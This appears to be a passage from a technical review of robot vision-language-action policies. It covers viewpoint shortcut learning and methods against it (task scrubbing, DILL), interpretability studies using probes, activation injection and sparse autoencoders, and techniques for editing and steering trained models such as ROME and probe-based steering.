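| Model | Success, swapped viewpoints | Shortcut rate | Success, original viewpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 10 → 73 | 0 → 0 | 62 → 74 |
| SmolVLA with older backbone | 4 → 64 | 45 → 0 | 37 → 66 |
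| MiniVLA | 0 → 26 | 100 → 0 | 50 → 44 |
| π0 | 0 → 48 | 99 → 0 | 70 → 69 |
| π0.5 | 0 → 28 | 100 → 28 | 66 → 45 |

For π0.5, scrubbing worked in two training runs and failed in the third, where the policy still took the shortcut about 90 per cent of the time. Scrubbing also made the policy worse at the original pairings.

On a real two-armed robot, the researchers tied each task to the colour of a cup and the presence of a blue towel. When they swapped these cues, SmolVLA with the older backbone followed the cues in every trial. After scrubbing, it followed the instruction and succeeded in every swapped trial. They trained only one policy per condition here, so the result does not show how much the outcome varies between training runs.

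The cue remains in the visual tokens after scrubbing. After training, a simple new classifier could still identify the task from them. Making the policy attend less to the image is not enough to prevent the shortcut either. When the researchers penalised that attention directly, π0 still took the shortcut in 68 per cent of swapped trials and π0.5 in 79 per cent.

Gerigk and colleagues chose *w* separately for each model and setting, partly by checking how well a trial policy performed on swapped pairings. A developer who does not know which cue will fail cannot run that check, and the researchers say there is still no reliable way to choose *w* from ordinary performance. They also tested only pairs of tasks. In a household with hundreds of tasks, the scene often gives useful information about what to do, and it is unclear how scrubbing would affect that information.

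### Predicting what happens next without the camera angle

*Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the policy a different training target. Its method, DILL, first trains two video encoders, networks that summarise a short clip as a list of numbers.

For the first encoder, the researchers alter the appearance of one clip in two ways, for example by changing the viewpoint or background. They train the encoder to give both versions similar summaries that differ from those of other clips, so it learns what happens in a clip. They train the second encoder to give similar summaries to two different clips altered in the same way, so it learns how a clip looks. Another term in the training objective discourages overlap between the two.

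The policy then learns to use the current image and instruction to predict the first encoder's summary of the next few moments. It also forms a summary of the present, which training keeps separate from the second encoder's output. The policy uses these two summaries to choose the robot's movements. The robot doesn't need either encoder when it is in use.

In a LIBERO test with two groups of tasks filmed from opposite sides, the same VLA without these additions never succeeded when the pairings of task and camera angle were swapped, and it had a shortcut score of 0.73. With DILL, its success rate was 0.58 and its shortcut score was 0.05. When the policy instead had to predict future features from an ordinary video encoder, which mix camera angle with task, it still never succeeded and had a shortcut score of 0.65. Predicting the future therefore helped only when the prediction target excluded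 camera angle.

On a real robot, a policy could avoid the shortcut without learning to predict the future. The ordinary policy followed its instruction in 29.7 per cent of swapped trials, compared with 80.2 per cent for DILL and 83.3 per cent for a version of DILL that predicted a summary of the present instead of the future. Neither DILL nor this version took the shortcut. DILL did about five percentage points better than this version under other visual changes, but that difference is roughly the size of the reported margins of error.

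They also tested DILL on the four visual changes in LIBERO-Plus, using only the main camera. It averaged 69.1 per cent, compared with 57.7 for the best existing policy they tested with the same input. An ordinary policy trained on the same altered source data as DILL reached only 38.2, so the extra variety alone does not explain the improvement. DILL's score fits neither group in the LIBERO-Plus table, because it never trained on images from the benchmark but its encoders learned to ignore similar kinds of change in other robot data.

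The success rates for DILL and task scrubbing are not directly comparable, because the two groups used different base models and test arrangements. Scrubbing needs a task label for every demonstration, while DILL needs a human-written list of changes that should not matter and a way to produce them. Kim and colleagues point out that a background may be irrelevant in one task and important in another, so a policy that ignores it everywhere could lose useful information. They also note that DILL does not cover cues such as the robot's starting position or the wording of instructions. Both methods still learn movements end to end but rely on people for some information about what a task consists of.

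### Narrow fine-tuning and broad training

Most of these failures followed training or fine-tuning on a small dataset. In the camera-angle experiments, nothing in the data favoured the instruction over the view. The results therefore do not show that statistical learning fails when the data distinguish between the two. The effect of the third object in the experiment by Xing and colleagues suggests that fairly modest additions to the data can be enough to do this.

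These experiments show that broad pretraining gives little protection. Both π0 and π0.5 had learned from large and varied robot datasets, yet fine-tuning on two tasks was enough to make them follow the camera almost every time. This matters because owners may want to adapt a general policy to their own robot with a small set of demonstrations. Gerigk and colleagues mention another method, DeLock, that recovers pretrained knowledge after fine-tuning, which suggests that fine-tuning can override a skill without erasing it.

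The spoon failure is harder to attribute to a small dataset, since those policies had trained on the pooled collection. But the datasets in that collection barely overlap, and Xing and colleagues found that each has much less visual variety than ordinary image datasets. The number of episodes is therefore a poor measure of how many combinations of task and scene a policy has seen.

The strongest counterevidence comes from policies whose developers planned the variety in their training data. Physical Intelligence tested π0.5 on chores such as tidying kitchens and bedrooms, in homes that were not in its training data. Xing and colleagues argue that it generalises better because its developers made little use of the pooled collection and instead kept some factors fixed while varying others systematically. The company presents a later model, π0.7, as a steerable generalist with emergent capabilities.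 Gerigk and colleagues attribute its improved generalisation to broader data combined with changes to the model and its training, so the data may be only part of the reason.

Success in unfamiliar homes is evidence against the unqualified claim that data-driven methods do not let robots generalise, because a policy cannot clean a new kitchen by memorising where things stood in an old one. However, the developer was testing its own models, and a new home changes many things without necessarily separating the cues a robot sees from the task it is given. Dirty dishes belong in the sink in nearly every kitchen, so a robot could put them there without using the instruction. An unusual request, such as putting the dishes on a chair, would test whether it uses the instruction.

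Yin and colleagues tested SimpleMemVLA more directly by editing the video of earlier events while keeping the current image and instruction fixed. In a task requiring a set number of pick-ups, they hid one completed pick-up, and the policy counted one fewer and did an extra one. In another task, they replaced a magenta colour cue with a red one, and the arm picked up the red block. Hiding irrelevant parts of the video did not change the policy's behaviour. The policy had learned from demonstrations with added labels that described each step in words, and in these tests its actions depended on the evidence the task required.

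## Studies of what is inside a learned policy

It is hard to tell what the numbers inside a learned policy represent, even with access to all of them. π0.5 has about three billion weights, and a program can also record its activations, the numbers the network computes internally while the robot moves. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what such numbers represent, and in the last two years researchers have begun applying it to robot policies.

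### Why weights do not read like a program

Programmers name variables so that other people can follow the code, but training only makes a policy's actions match the demonstrations or earn more reward. A legible network therefore has no advantage during training over an illegible one that behaves the same way.

Suppose one layer of a network stores the position of a bolt as two numbers, *x* and *y*. A second network stores *x* + *y* and *x* − *y*, and its next layer recovers *x* as half their sum and *y* as half their difference. The two networks choose the same action for every image, so they have the same training error. But in the second network each unit mixes both coordinates, so neither coordinate can be read from one unit alone.

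*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) makes this point in general form. In some layers, one can apply any reversible linear transformation to the activations and undo it in the next layer's weights without changing the model's outputs. Other layers apply a nonlinear function to each unit separately, which makes single units somewhat more likely to represent single features. A feature is a property of the input, such as the presence of a cup. Some units in image networks do respond to one recognisable feature, such as a curve, but this seems to be rare in large language models. Many units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things.

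### Superposition

A network may also have to store more features than it has units, such as three features in two units. Elhage and colleagues call this superposition.

Give each feature a direction in a plane, with 120 degrees between any two of them:

*w*₁ = (1, 0), *w*₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), *w*₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The layer stores the sum of the active features' directions. To read a feature, the next layer multiplies the stored numbers by that feature's direction and adds the results. If only the first feature is active, the layer stores (1, 0). Reading the first feature correctly gives 1, but reading the second gives 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 0.87 = −0.5, although the second feature is absent. ReLU, a common nonlinear function, removes this error, called interference, by replacing negative numbers with zero.

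| Active features | Stored numbers | Readings of features 1, 2, 3 | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The scheme works perfectly when one feature is active, halves the readings when two are active, and cannot distinguish all three from none. Whether that matters depends on how often features are active together. If each is active 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others, about 1 per cent of the inputs with any active feature have more than one. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes the interference as distortion traded for capacity.

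The first unit in this example responds to all three features and the second responds to two, so neither corresponds to a single feature. Someone who knows the three directions can still interpret the layer, but in a trained network nobody knows them in advance.

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to store five features of differing importance in two units. When the features were nearly always active, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, the network stored four, and at 90 per cent it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Larger layers have room for far more features, because the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with the number of units. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of this applies to real networks.

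*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys later findings. It notes that polysemantic units do not prove superposition, because the scrambling described above also produces them. It also compares ways of reading features from a layer. A single linear formula that must work for every combination of active features needs a layer whose width grows almost with the square of the number active at once. A search for the smallest set of features that explains the activations can succeed with a width roughly proportional to that number. A linear readout can therefore miss information that the layer contains.

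### Probes, injection and sparse autoencoders

A probe is a small model, usually linear, that researchers train to predict a known fact from recorded activations. If it succeeds on new recordings, the activations contain that information in an easily readable form, but this doesn't show that the policy uses it. Grant and colleagues used probes on late layers to identify which kind of instruction a model had received, with over 99 per cent accuracy for every language-capable model they tested. Yet when they told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 trials, slightly more often than when given the normal instruction. Changing the name of the object made no significant difference to the gripper's final position, although one of the three tests was too small to be very informative.

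Activation injection tests use. Researchers record the activations *h* at layer *l* during run A, and then overwrite those of run B with them at every time step *t*:

*h*ᴮ(*l*, *t*) ← *h*ᴬ(*l*, *t*)

If run B changes as one would expect from the copied activations, later parts of the network must be using them. Gerigk and colleagues also intervened on the network by masking attention, but this blocked information instead of replacing it. All such interventions can push a network into states it never reaches by itself, so a good control injects a random vector of the same size.

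Both methods need the experimenter to say beforehand which fact or which pair of runs to examine. A sparse autoencoder looks for features without being told what they are. It is a second network that re-expresses the activations *h* as a long list *z* of mostly zeros and then reconstructs them. In the version Grant and colleagues used,

*z* = TopK(*W*(*h* − *b*))

*ĥ* = *W*ᵀ*z* + *b*

TopK keeps the 64 largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts *W* and *b* until the reconstruction *ĥ* is close to *h*. The part of π0.5 that generates movements has 1,024 activations per position. A list eight times as long has 8,192 entries, and fewer than 1 per cent of them are active at once. Researchers hope that each entry corresponds to one feature.

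A person or program then has to name the entries. Grant and colleagues looked for entries that were more active in tasks involving a particular concept, such as opening or a wine bottle, and collected 79 concept names across five VLAs. Because a name shows only that an entry tends to be active when a concept is present, they also removed entries one at a time to test whether the policy depended on them. Removal had no effect in 28 to 92 per cent of the combinations of concept and task, depending on the model. They take this as a sign that several entries share each concept.

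In their survey of superposition, Shi and colleagues rank claims about features on a six-level scale, from presence in the activations to an explanation of the network's computation. A successful probe supports a claim near the bottom, while claims near the top require altering the feature and measuring what the network then does.

### Copying one task's activations into another

Grant and colleagues tested whether a VLA uses the scene to determine where to move or replays a movement tied to fixed positions. Their main experiment used π0.5, which combines a pretrained image-and-text network with an action expert, a smaller 18-layer network that turns the first network's output into movements. They recorded the outputs of the expert's last two layers during a successful run of task A. They then gave the policy scene B and the instruction for task B, and at every step replaced those layers'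 outputs with the recorded ones.

To classify the result, they compared directions of movement. Let cos(*a*, *b*) be 1 when two action vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For each step they computed

Δ = cos(actions, actions in A) − cos(actions, actions in B)

A positive Δ means the robot moved more like it had in task A. Values between −0.05 and 0.05 counted as ties. π0.5 followed the path of task A in 99.6 per cent of 1,968 episodes. The table gives the percentages for all five VLAs.

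| Model | Followed task A, ties excluded | Followed task A, ties included | Succeeded at task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 99.6 | 99.6 | 2.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.4 | 77.9 | 5.0 |
| X-VLA | 99.8 | 52.8 | 0.0 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 57.0 | 6.7 | 0.0 |
| SmolVLA | 52.1 | 52.1 | 0.0 |

The second column uses the gripper's speed and direction for X-VLA and GR00T, so not all of its rows are comparable. The strong result is well supported only for π0.5 and, to a lesser degree, OpenVLA-OFT. Injection stopped every model from doing task B, but this is a weaker finding because almost any large disturbance would do the same.

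A random vector of the same size did not reproduce the effect. With it, π0.5 moved more as in task A in 45.5 per cent of 200 episodes, about what chance would give. The effect also grew as more of the activations' value came from task A. When a quarter came from task A and the rest from the current run, 4 of 35 episodes followed task A, compared with 34 of 35 when the two were mixed equally.

Other checks suggest that the 99.6 per cent reflects the general direction of movement more than the exact path. When the researchers compared the shapes of whole paths, 87 per cent of 338 episodes were closer to task A. For episodes in long tasks, the rate was only 46 per cent, which they attributed to differences in length. In a separate set of 54 episodes, shuffling the order of the recorded steps lowered the rate only from 100 to 87 per cent.

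Grant and colleagues conclude that the policy has learned "coordinate-bound motor programs", movements anchored to fixed places in the workspace. The main experiment alone cannot establish this, because they injected into the network's last two layers. They report that with the same starting noise, the copied layers reproduce the recorded action exactly, so the network has finished computing the movement by that stage. A policy that found the object by sight and then worked out how to reach it would also repeat its old movement if someone copied those layers.

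Grant and colleagues attribute SmolVLA's 52.1 per cent to a design that mixes image, text and movement information at many layers. But with SmolVLA's software, they could replace only one part of each layer's contribution, and the rest of what the network had computed from scene B passed through unchanged. Some of the difference between the models may therefore come from this weaker intervention.

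### The same test on a real arm

The researchers repeated the test on a UR10e, an industrial robot arm, with a version of π0.5 trained on seven tabletop tasks. When they told the arm to put a soft toy in a bowl but injected activations from stacking blocks, it stacked the blocks in all 26 trials. When they told it to stack the blocks but injected activations from the toy task, it went for the toy in all 26 trials and completed the toy task in 18. In the other eight, it usually failed because the toy slipped from its grip. Without injection, the arm never did the wrong task in 49 trials, and with random vectors it did so once in 48.

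They then moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from its recorded position. In all 50 trials, the injected arm went to the old position, grasped once and released. If another block was there, the arm picked it up; otherwise it grasped nothing. When two blocks were swapped, the arm built a neat stack in the wrong colours.

But when the researchers left the activations alone and gave the matching instruction, the same policy reached the moved object. It could evidently use its cameras to find the object, at least over this distance. The recorded movement was tied to the old position. The better evidence that VLAs depend on trained positions still comes from simpler tests, in which the policy misses a moved object without anyone changing its activations. Grant and colleagues add one such case, a long task in which π0.5 failed for 25 consecutive starting layouts but succeeded in most of the layouts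 on either side.

They also acknowledge that the movements might be anchored to something in the scene instead of the workspace. They did not try moving the whole simulated world at once, which would distinguish the two possibilities.

### Where the goal is stored

In a more informative injection experiment, the researchers replaced the instruction with meaningless filler of the same length. π0.5 completed the chosen task in 12 of 150 episodes, compared with 139 with the real instruction. The researchers then kept the filler but, in one early layer of the image-and-text network, replaced the activations at the filler positions with averages recorded under the real instruction. Success rose to 137 of 150. With edits made for a different task, π0.5 completed the chosen task only twice.

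The policy could use the current images here, so this result is good evidence that it gets its goal from those positions. Similar edits worked in four of the five VLAs but took different forms. π0.5 stores much of the goal as a single direction shared by all the instruction's positions, whereas SmolVLA requires a different adjustment at each position. The edits restored goals that the policy had already learned to pursue in that scene, and no competing instruction was present.

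Policies vary widely in how much they depend on the instruction. When the instruction was left empty, π0.5's success rate fell from 92.6 to 5.8 per cent on tasks where a single scene allows several goals, and from 91.0 to 31.6 per cent on tasks where the scene makes the goal fairly clear. On the latter tasks, also with an empty instruction, OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded in 96 per cent of trials and SmolVLA in none. Most of these results contradict the general claim that VLAs ignore language.

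### Good reconstructions that ruin the behaviour

Grant and colleagues also tested whether sparse autoencoders preserve the information a policy needs. They replaced the activations in π0.5's action expert with the autoencoder's reconstruction while the robot performed tasks in LIBERO. When the autoencoder handled each position separately, average success fell from 89.9 to 81.3 per cent. When it first averaged over the 50 positions that represent the next 50 movements, success fell to 3.3 per cent, although the reconstruction explained over 95 per cent of the variance.

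An invented example shows how both figures can be true. Suppose that 97 per cent of the variation in the activations is common to all 50 positions and 3 per cent distinguishes one position from another. Averaging keeps the first part and discards the second, so it explains 97 per cent of the variance. But all 50 movements then come from the same activations, and if the discarded part encoded whether the arm is approaching, gripping or letting go, the policy has lost that information. A component's share of the variance is therefore a poor guide to how much the behaviour depends on it.

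The damage depends on the model and on how researchers put the autoencoder's reconstruction back into it. SmolVLA did equally well with and without averaging. OpenVLA-OFT collapsed much as π0.5 did, but in one test its success rate recovered from zero to 73.3 per cent when the researchers kept the original activations and only added the autoencoder's changes to them. This preserves whatever the autoencoder has missed. They did not try this method with averaging on π0.5.

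Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, found a similar gap without any averaging. In a middle layer of the original OpenVLA, their reconstruction explained 99.9 per cent of the variance, but using it reduced success from 68 per cent to zero. OpenVLA chooses each part of a movement from 256 fixed steps, so a slight error can make it select the wrong step, and these mistakes build up. π0.5, which outputs continuous values, kept at least 95 per cent success at every layer they tested. A developer who checks only the reconstruction error could therefore be studying features of a policy that no longer works.

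### Features linked to events

Naming features is harder in a robot than in a language model, where one can read the passages that activate a feature. Jin and colleagues use a program to find the moments when the gripper's path bends and group similar moments across runs into events such as approaching, grasping and releasing. The program uses only the camera images and the robot's motion, so the features cannot influence how it defines the events. They then score every feature by how sharply its activity jumps or switches at those events.

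To test the scores, they set top-ranked features to zero, one at a time. For comparison, they did the same with the features that were most active overall and with randomly chosen features. The table shows the average success rate, in per cent, for one layer from each part they examined.

| Part of the policy | No change | Event-linked | Most active | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, last layer | 68.0 | 48.8 | 63.5 | 68.7 |
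| π0.5, image-and-text network | 96.8 | 94.2 | 94.0 | 95.8 |
| π0.5, action expert | 96.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 88.3 |

In OpenVLA, the link to events clearly helped to find features that matter. It did not in π0.5, where removing one feature from the image-and-text network hardly affected success, and removing almost any highly active feature from the action expert made the policy fail.

Removing features chosen for one task harmed other tasks about as much, so many of these features probably take part in computations that all the tasks share. The results therefore don't show that a feature linked to grasping is specific to grasping. Jin and colleagues say that the meaning of individual features remains unclear, but they did find some that could be used to steer behaviour by changing how high the robot lifted a bowl.

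### How words affect the movement

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) studied how particular kinds of words affect the movements that π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 predict. They took 10,000 moments from LIBERO demonstrations and altered the instructions in five ways: substituting a synonym, using a more general word, reversing a direction such as left or right, naming an object absent from the scene, and deleting the text. They then measured, layer by layer, how the altered instruction's activations affected the predicted movement.

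Reversed directions and empty instructions affected both models strongly, and the other changes affected them much less. In GR00T, naming an absent object had almost the same effect as using a synonym. These two changes should affect a system that understood the instruction very differently, since a synonym leaves the task unchanged and an absent object makes it impossible. Similarly, Grant and colleagues observed that the object's name had little influence on where π0.5 reached.

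Wulff and Cangelosi describe the earlier work as showing that these policies rely almost entirely on vision, and add that language is still active inside them. Neither study shows that the models interpret direction words correctly. Wulff and Cangelosi ran no robot, simulated or real, and compared every prediction with the original demonstration, so a policy that correctly went left when told to would score as badly as one whose predictions the new word had merely disrupted.

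Their paper contains another warning about methods. Exact injection needs a separate run of the network for every layer and position, so researchers often estimate the effect from the gradient:

effect ≈ (*a*_clean − *a*_altered) · ∇*M*

*a* stands for the activations under the original and the altered instruction, *M* is the prediction error, and the gradient ∇*M* is the rate at which the error changes with each activation. In GR00T, the estimates agreed closely with exact injection (correlation 0.95). In π0.5 they hardly agreed (0.09), and for reversed directions they had the wrong sign. Similarity measures could also mislead in GR00T, because reversing a direction changed the overall pattern of activations very little but had one of the largest effects on the output.

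### Whether there is a clean structure to find

Part of the case for optimism comes from networks that play Othello. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a network only to continue lists of legal moves, without showing it a board or the rules. A nonlinear probe could still recover the state of each square from the network's activations, with an error of under 2 per cent. When they altered the activations so that the probe's output matched a different board, the network began to predict moves that were legal on that board, even when no real game could have produced it. This shows that the network used its internal representation of the board to predict moves.

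Linear probes had done much worse, which suggested that the network stored the board in a complicated form. In 2023, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg showed that a linear probe works well if it distinguishes the current player's discs from the opponent's, instead of black from white. The structure was simple, but the earlier probes used the wrong variables, so a failed probe is weak evidence that information is missing.

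This is compatible with Vafa and colleagues' finding that an Othello network made little use of the board, because they tested the network on new tasks rather than the one it had originally learned.

Researchers can't check a list of a robot policy's features against a known answer, as they can with the Othello board. Shi and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common tests. The results also depend on choices researchers make beforehand, such as the number of features. For π0.5's action expert, Grant and colleagues used up to 8,192 features per layer and Jin and colleagues used 1,024, so the two lists cannot both be the inventory of what the layer represents.

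In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux and colleagues raised a more basic doubt about whether looking inside a network can show which method it uses. They trained small networks on simple logical functions so that they could search exhaustively for explanations. One such function is "exactly one of *a* and *b* is true", which a system could compute as "*a* or *b*, but not both", or as "*a* without *b*, or *b* without *a*". They found that several parts of a network could each reproduce its whole behaviour, a single part allowed several interpretations, and several algorithms matched the internal states equally well under the usual causal tests.

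These networks are tiny, and stricter tests might rule out some of the alternatives. Méloux and colleagues also ask whether an explanation has to be unique, since one that predicts a system's behaviour and lets people control it may be good enough. This would suit an engineer who wants to know whether a robot will follow a moved basket. It is less reassuring for an auditor, because two explanations that have made the same predictions on every test so far can make different ones in the next situation.

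Kumar, Clune, Lehman and Stanley accept that networks have internal structure but doubt that ordinary training makes it clean. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, also from 2025, compares pairs of small networks that draw the same picture, such as a skull, by computing a colour for each position. One network in each pair came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures over many generations by choosing the variants they liked. The researchers trained the other by gradient descent to reproduce the finished picture.

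The two networks produced practically identical outputs but represented the image differently inside. In the Picbreeder skull, changing a single weight could open the mouth or close an eye while leaving the rest of the face intact. In the trained copy, changing a weight tended to distort several unrelated parts at once. The researchers call the trained copy's representation fractured and entangled because the network computes what should be one concept, such as the symmetry of the face, separately in several places and mixes it with other concepts.

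Each of these networks draws only one picture, and it is not known whether large models trained on varied data have the same fault. The comparison is hard to repeat with a robot policy because it requires a second network with the same behaviour and a cleaner internal structure. But it does show that a network's training error and output are not enough to tell whether its internal structure is clean.

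## Experiments in changing a trained model

An engineer may be able to change a network without being able to read it. Suppose the owner of the soup robot wants soup to go into a cupboard, with everything else unchanged. In a conventional program, this could mean changing one line. With a learned policy, the owner has five main options.

| Method | What it changes | Main cost | What else it may disturb |
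|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining from scratch | All the weights | The full dataset and a full training run | Anything, since a new run can learn a different rule |
| Fine-tuning | All the weights, or a small added set | New examples and a shorter training run | Skills learned earlier |
| Editing weights directly | One or a few weight matrices | Little computing per fact | Related facts and earlier edits |
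| Steering | Activations, while the model runs | Finding which activations to change | Other behaviour that uses the same activations |
| Supplying facts in the input or from an outside memory | Only what the model receives | Longer inputs or a search at each use | Usually little, but the model may ignore the facts |

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, list four properties that researchers look for in an edit. The edit should work for the request used to make it, for rewordings of that request and for reasoning that depends on it, without changing unrelated knowledge. Language models are convenient for testing this because a fact is easier to state and check than a movement.

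### Writing a fact into a weight matrix

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) first looked for where GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, recalls a fact. They gave it the start of a true statement, such as one that places the Space Needle in Seattle, and added noise to the numbers representing the subject's name. Across 1,000 statements, this lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. They then repeated the noisy run but restored the original activations at one layer and one position in the text. Restoring layer 15 at the end of the subject's name recovered 8.7 points. Most of the effect came from the feed-forward parts of the middle layers, which process each position separately. They concluded that these parts act as a memory that takes in a subject and outputs its known properties.

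Their editing method, ROME, treats one weight matrix *W* in such a layer as this memory. A key *k* is the list of numbers that enters the matrix when the model reads a subject's name, and the value *Wk* is what comes out. To make the key *k*\* produce a new value *v*\*, ROME replaces *W* with

*W*′ = *W* + (*v*\* − *Wk*\*)(*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ / (*k*\*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*\*)

The symbol ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. *C* is *KK*ᵀ, where the columns of *K* are many other keys, so it shows which directions keys commonly take. The researchers estimated *C* once from Wikipedia text, and *C*⁻¹ is its inverse. Multiplying *W*′ by *k*\* gives exactly *v*\*, and of all the matrices that do this, *W*′ changes the values of the other keys least in total squared error.

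The researchers find *k*\* by averaging the subject's key over 50 short random texts that end in the subject's name. They find *v*\* by searching for an output that makes the model give the new answer, with a penalty for changing how the model continues a phrase such as "Space Needle is a".

The formula also shows the side effects. For any other key *k*, the output changes by

*W*′*k* − *Wk* = (*v*\* − *Wk*\*) × (*k*\*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*) / (*k*\*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*\*)

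If *C* is the identity matrix, the fraction becomes *k*\*ᵀ*k* / *k*\*ᵀ*k*\*. A key with the same length as *k*\* and a cosine similarity of 0.3 to it therefore receives 30 per cent of the change. Only keys at right angles to *k*\* receive none of it, and a layer that stores features in superposition cannot keep all its keys at right angles to one another.

A realistic *C* changes how strongly the edit affects other keys. Suppose that *k*\* = (1, 1) and that other keys have a mean square nine times as large along the first direction as along the second. A key of the same length as *k*\* in the first direction, (1.41, 0), would receive 71 per cent of the change if *C* were the identity, but receives 14 per cent with this *C*. For a key in the second direction, (0, 1.41), the share rises from 71 to 127 per cent. ROME therefore reduces side effects along directions that keys often take and increases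 them along directions that keys rarely take.

On a standard test of 10,000 facts, GPT-2 XL gave the desired answer 22.2 per cent of the time before editing and 99.8 per cent afterwards. Fine-tuning a single layer did almost as well, at 99.6 per cent. Fine-tuning with a limit on how much each weight could change reached 92.3 per cent, but the model then answered reworded questions correctly only 47.2 per cent of the time.

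### Consequences and locations

ROME edits one fact at a time and in one direction. An edit that places the Space Needle in Paris changes what the model retrieves when a prompt mentions "Space Needle". A question about landmarks in Paris uses a different key, so changing its answer requires a second edit.

The same limitation affects facts that follow from the edited one. If the Space Needle is in Paris, it is also in France, and its ticket office takes euros. The search for *v*\* targets only one answer and includes no step that works out the others. In 2023, Cohen and colleagues tested such consequences and found that edited models often gave answers inconsistent with the edit.

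*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that where tracing locates a fact is a poor guide to where editing works best. ROME's default layer is chosen from averaged tracing results, which point to layer 6 in GPT-J, another language model. Meng and colleagues had themselves conjectured that any of the middle layers could store a given fact. A successful edit shows that a layer can control an answer, but not that the model normally stores the fact there. An engineer therefore can't rely on even an accurate map of the network to show where to make a repair.

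### Editing under realistic conditions

Yang and colleagues asked why editing methods that scored about 96 per cent in published tests seemed less useful in practice. They collected questions that language models had answered wrongly, used six methods to edit in the right answers, and then had the models answer in the ordinary way. For Llama-2-7b-chat, average success was 38.5 per cent. ROME scored 58.5 per cent, a restricted form of fine-tuning called FT-M scored 61.1, and GRACE, which keeps its edits in an added module, scored 1.2.

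Much of the gap came from the old way of testing, which fed the model the correct beginning of the answer at each step, so an early mistake could not lead to later ones. It also cut the model's output off at the length of the correct answer. When asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, an edited model gave the right name, Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen, and then kept repeating it. Other models added false or irrelevant statements. In a controlled comparison on Llama-3-8b, letting the model generate until it stopped on its own lowered ROME's success from 95.4 to 47.8 per cent. Some of these failures have more to do with how the model ends its answer than with what it has stored, but a user would still see them.

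Repeated editing did far more damage. After 1,000 sequential edits, the success rate averaged about 9 per cent across methods and models. FT-M did best, with 40.5 per cent. Models edited with ROME answered at most 3 per cent of unrelated questions as they should. GRACE preserved all the unrelated answers, but models edited with it gave the new answers only about 2 per cent of the time.

To see how the decline happens, the researchers made 100 edits in five batches of 20 with MEMIT, an extension of ROME for editing many facts together. The first batch worked well initially, but each later batch damaged those first edits, and the later edits were less successful. MEMIT worked best when it made all its edits in one batch, which is of little use to someone who discovers errors one at a time.

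These tests cover three fairly small open models and six methods from 2024 or earlier. They do not test supplying new facts in the input, which Yang and colleagues acknowledge may do better on such questions. That method suits facts that change often, such as where the soup is today. It works for a robot only if the policy uses what it receives, and many of the VLAs tested with altered instructions did not.

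### Steering speed, height and object choice

Steering does not change a model's weights, so an engineer can switch it off. A feed-forward layer's output is a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by the activity of one unit. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) found the words that each vector makes most likely and grouped units whose words concerned speed, such as "fast" or "slow". They then held a group's activity at a constant value while OpenVLA performed simulated tasks. The "fast" groups made the arm move 28 per cent further on average than the "slow" groups. The method needs no new robot data, but its effect ranged from almost nothing to large, depending on the settings.

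Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, added a measurement of how much steering each situation needs. They train a linear probe to predict a feature of the robot's behaviour, such as how high it will lift an object, from the average activations *x* at one layer:

*p* = *w*ᵀ*x* + *b*

If the prediction *p* falls outside a permitted range, they add to the activations the smallest shift that brings it to the nearest limit *t*:

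*u* = (*t* − *p*)*w* / ‖*w*‖²

Since *w*ᵀ*u* = *t* − *p*, the new prediction is exactly *t*. If the prediction is already within the range, nothing is added. The calculation slows the policy by about 1 per cent.

The researchers used π0.5 to compare this with changing the instruction and with the method of Häon and colleagues. The table shows the percentage of trials in which the robot did what they preferred. The wine bottle test was a simulation with 100 trials per method, and the other tests used a real arm, with 50 trials per method.

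| Preferred behaviour | Unchanged policy | Changed instruction | Fixed activity in chosen units | Probe-based steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp a wine bottle by its base | 28 | 40 | 3 | 73 |
| Grasp a full coffee mug by its handle | 14 | 46 | 38 | 74 |
| Pick a banana, not a fork, for a blender | 52 | 40 | 64 | 100 |
| Pick a glass bowl, not a plastic one, for an oven | 48 | 62 | 94 | 100 |

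These improvements are large, but the unchanged policy already showed the preferred behaviour in some trials. Steering made that behaviour more frequent, which is easier than adding a new one. The last two tests recorded only which object the robot picked up, not whether it completed the task. The formula also guarantees only the probe's prediction, not the robot's behaviour. In about a quarter of the mug trials, the robot still put a finger in the coffee when it gripped the mug by the rim.

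Steering limited how high the robot lifted an object far better than changing the instruction did. But directly clipping the commanded movements also worked well, and it requires no access to the network. A simple rule outside the policy may therefore be enough when an engineer can state a requirement in terms of motion. Such a rule can't make the robot choose a banana over a fork, because the commanded movements contain no information about what the object is.

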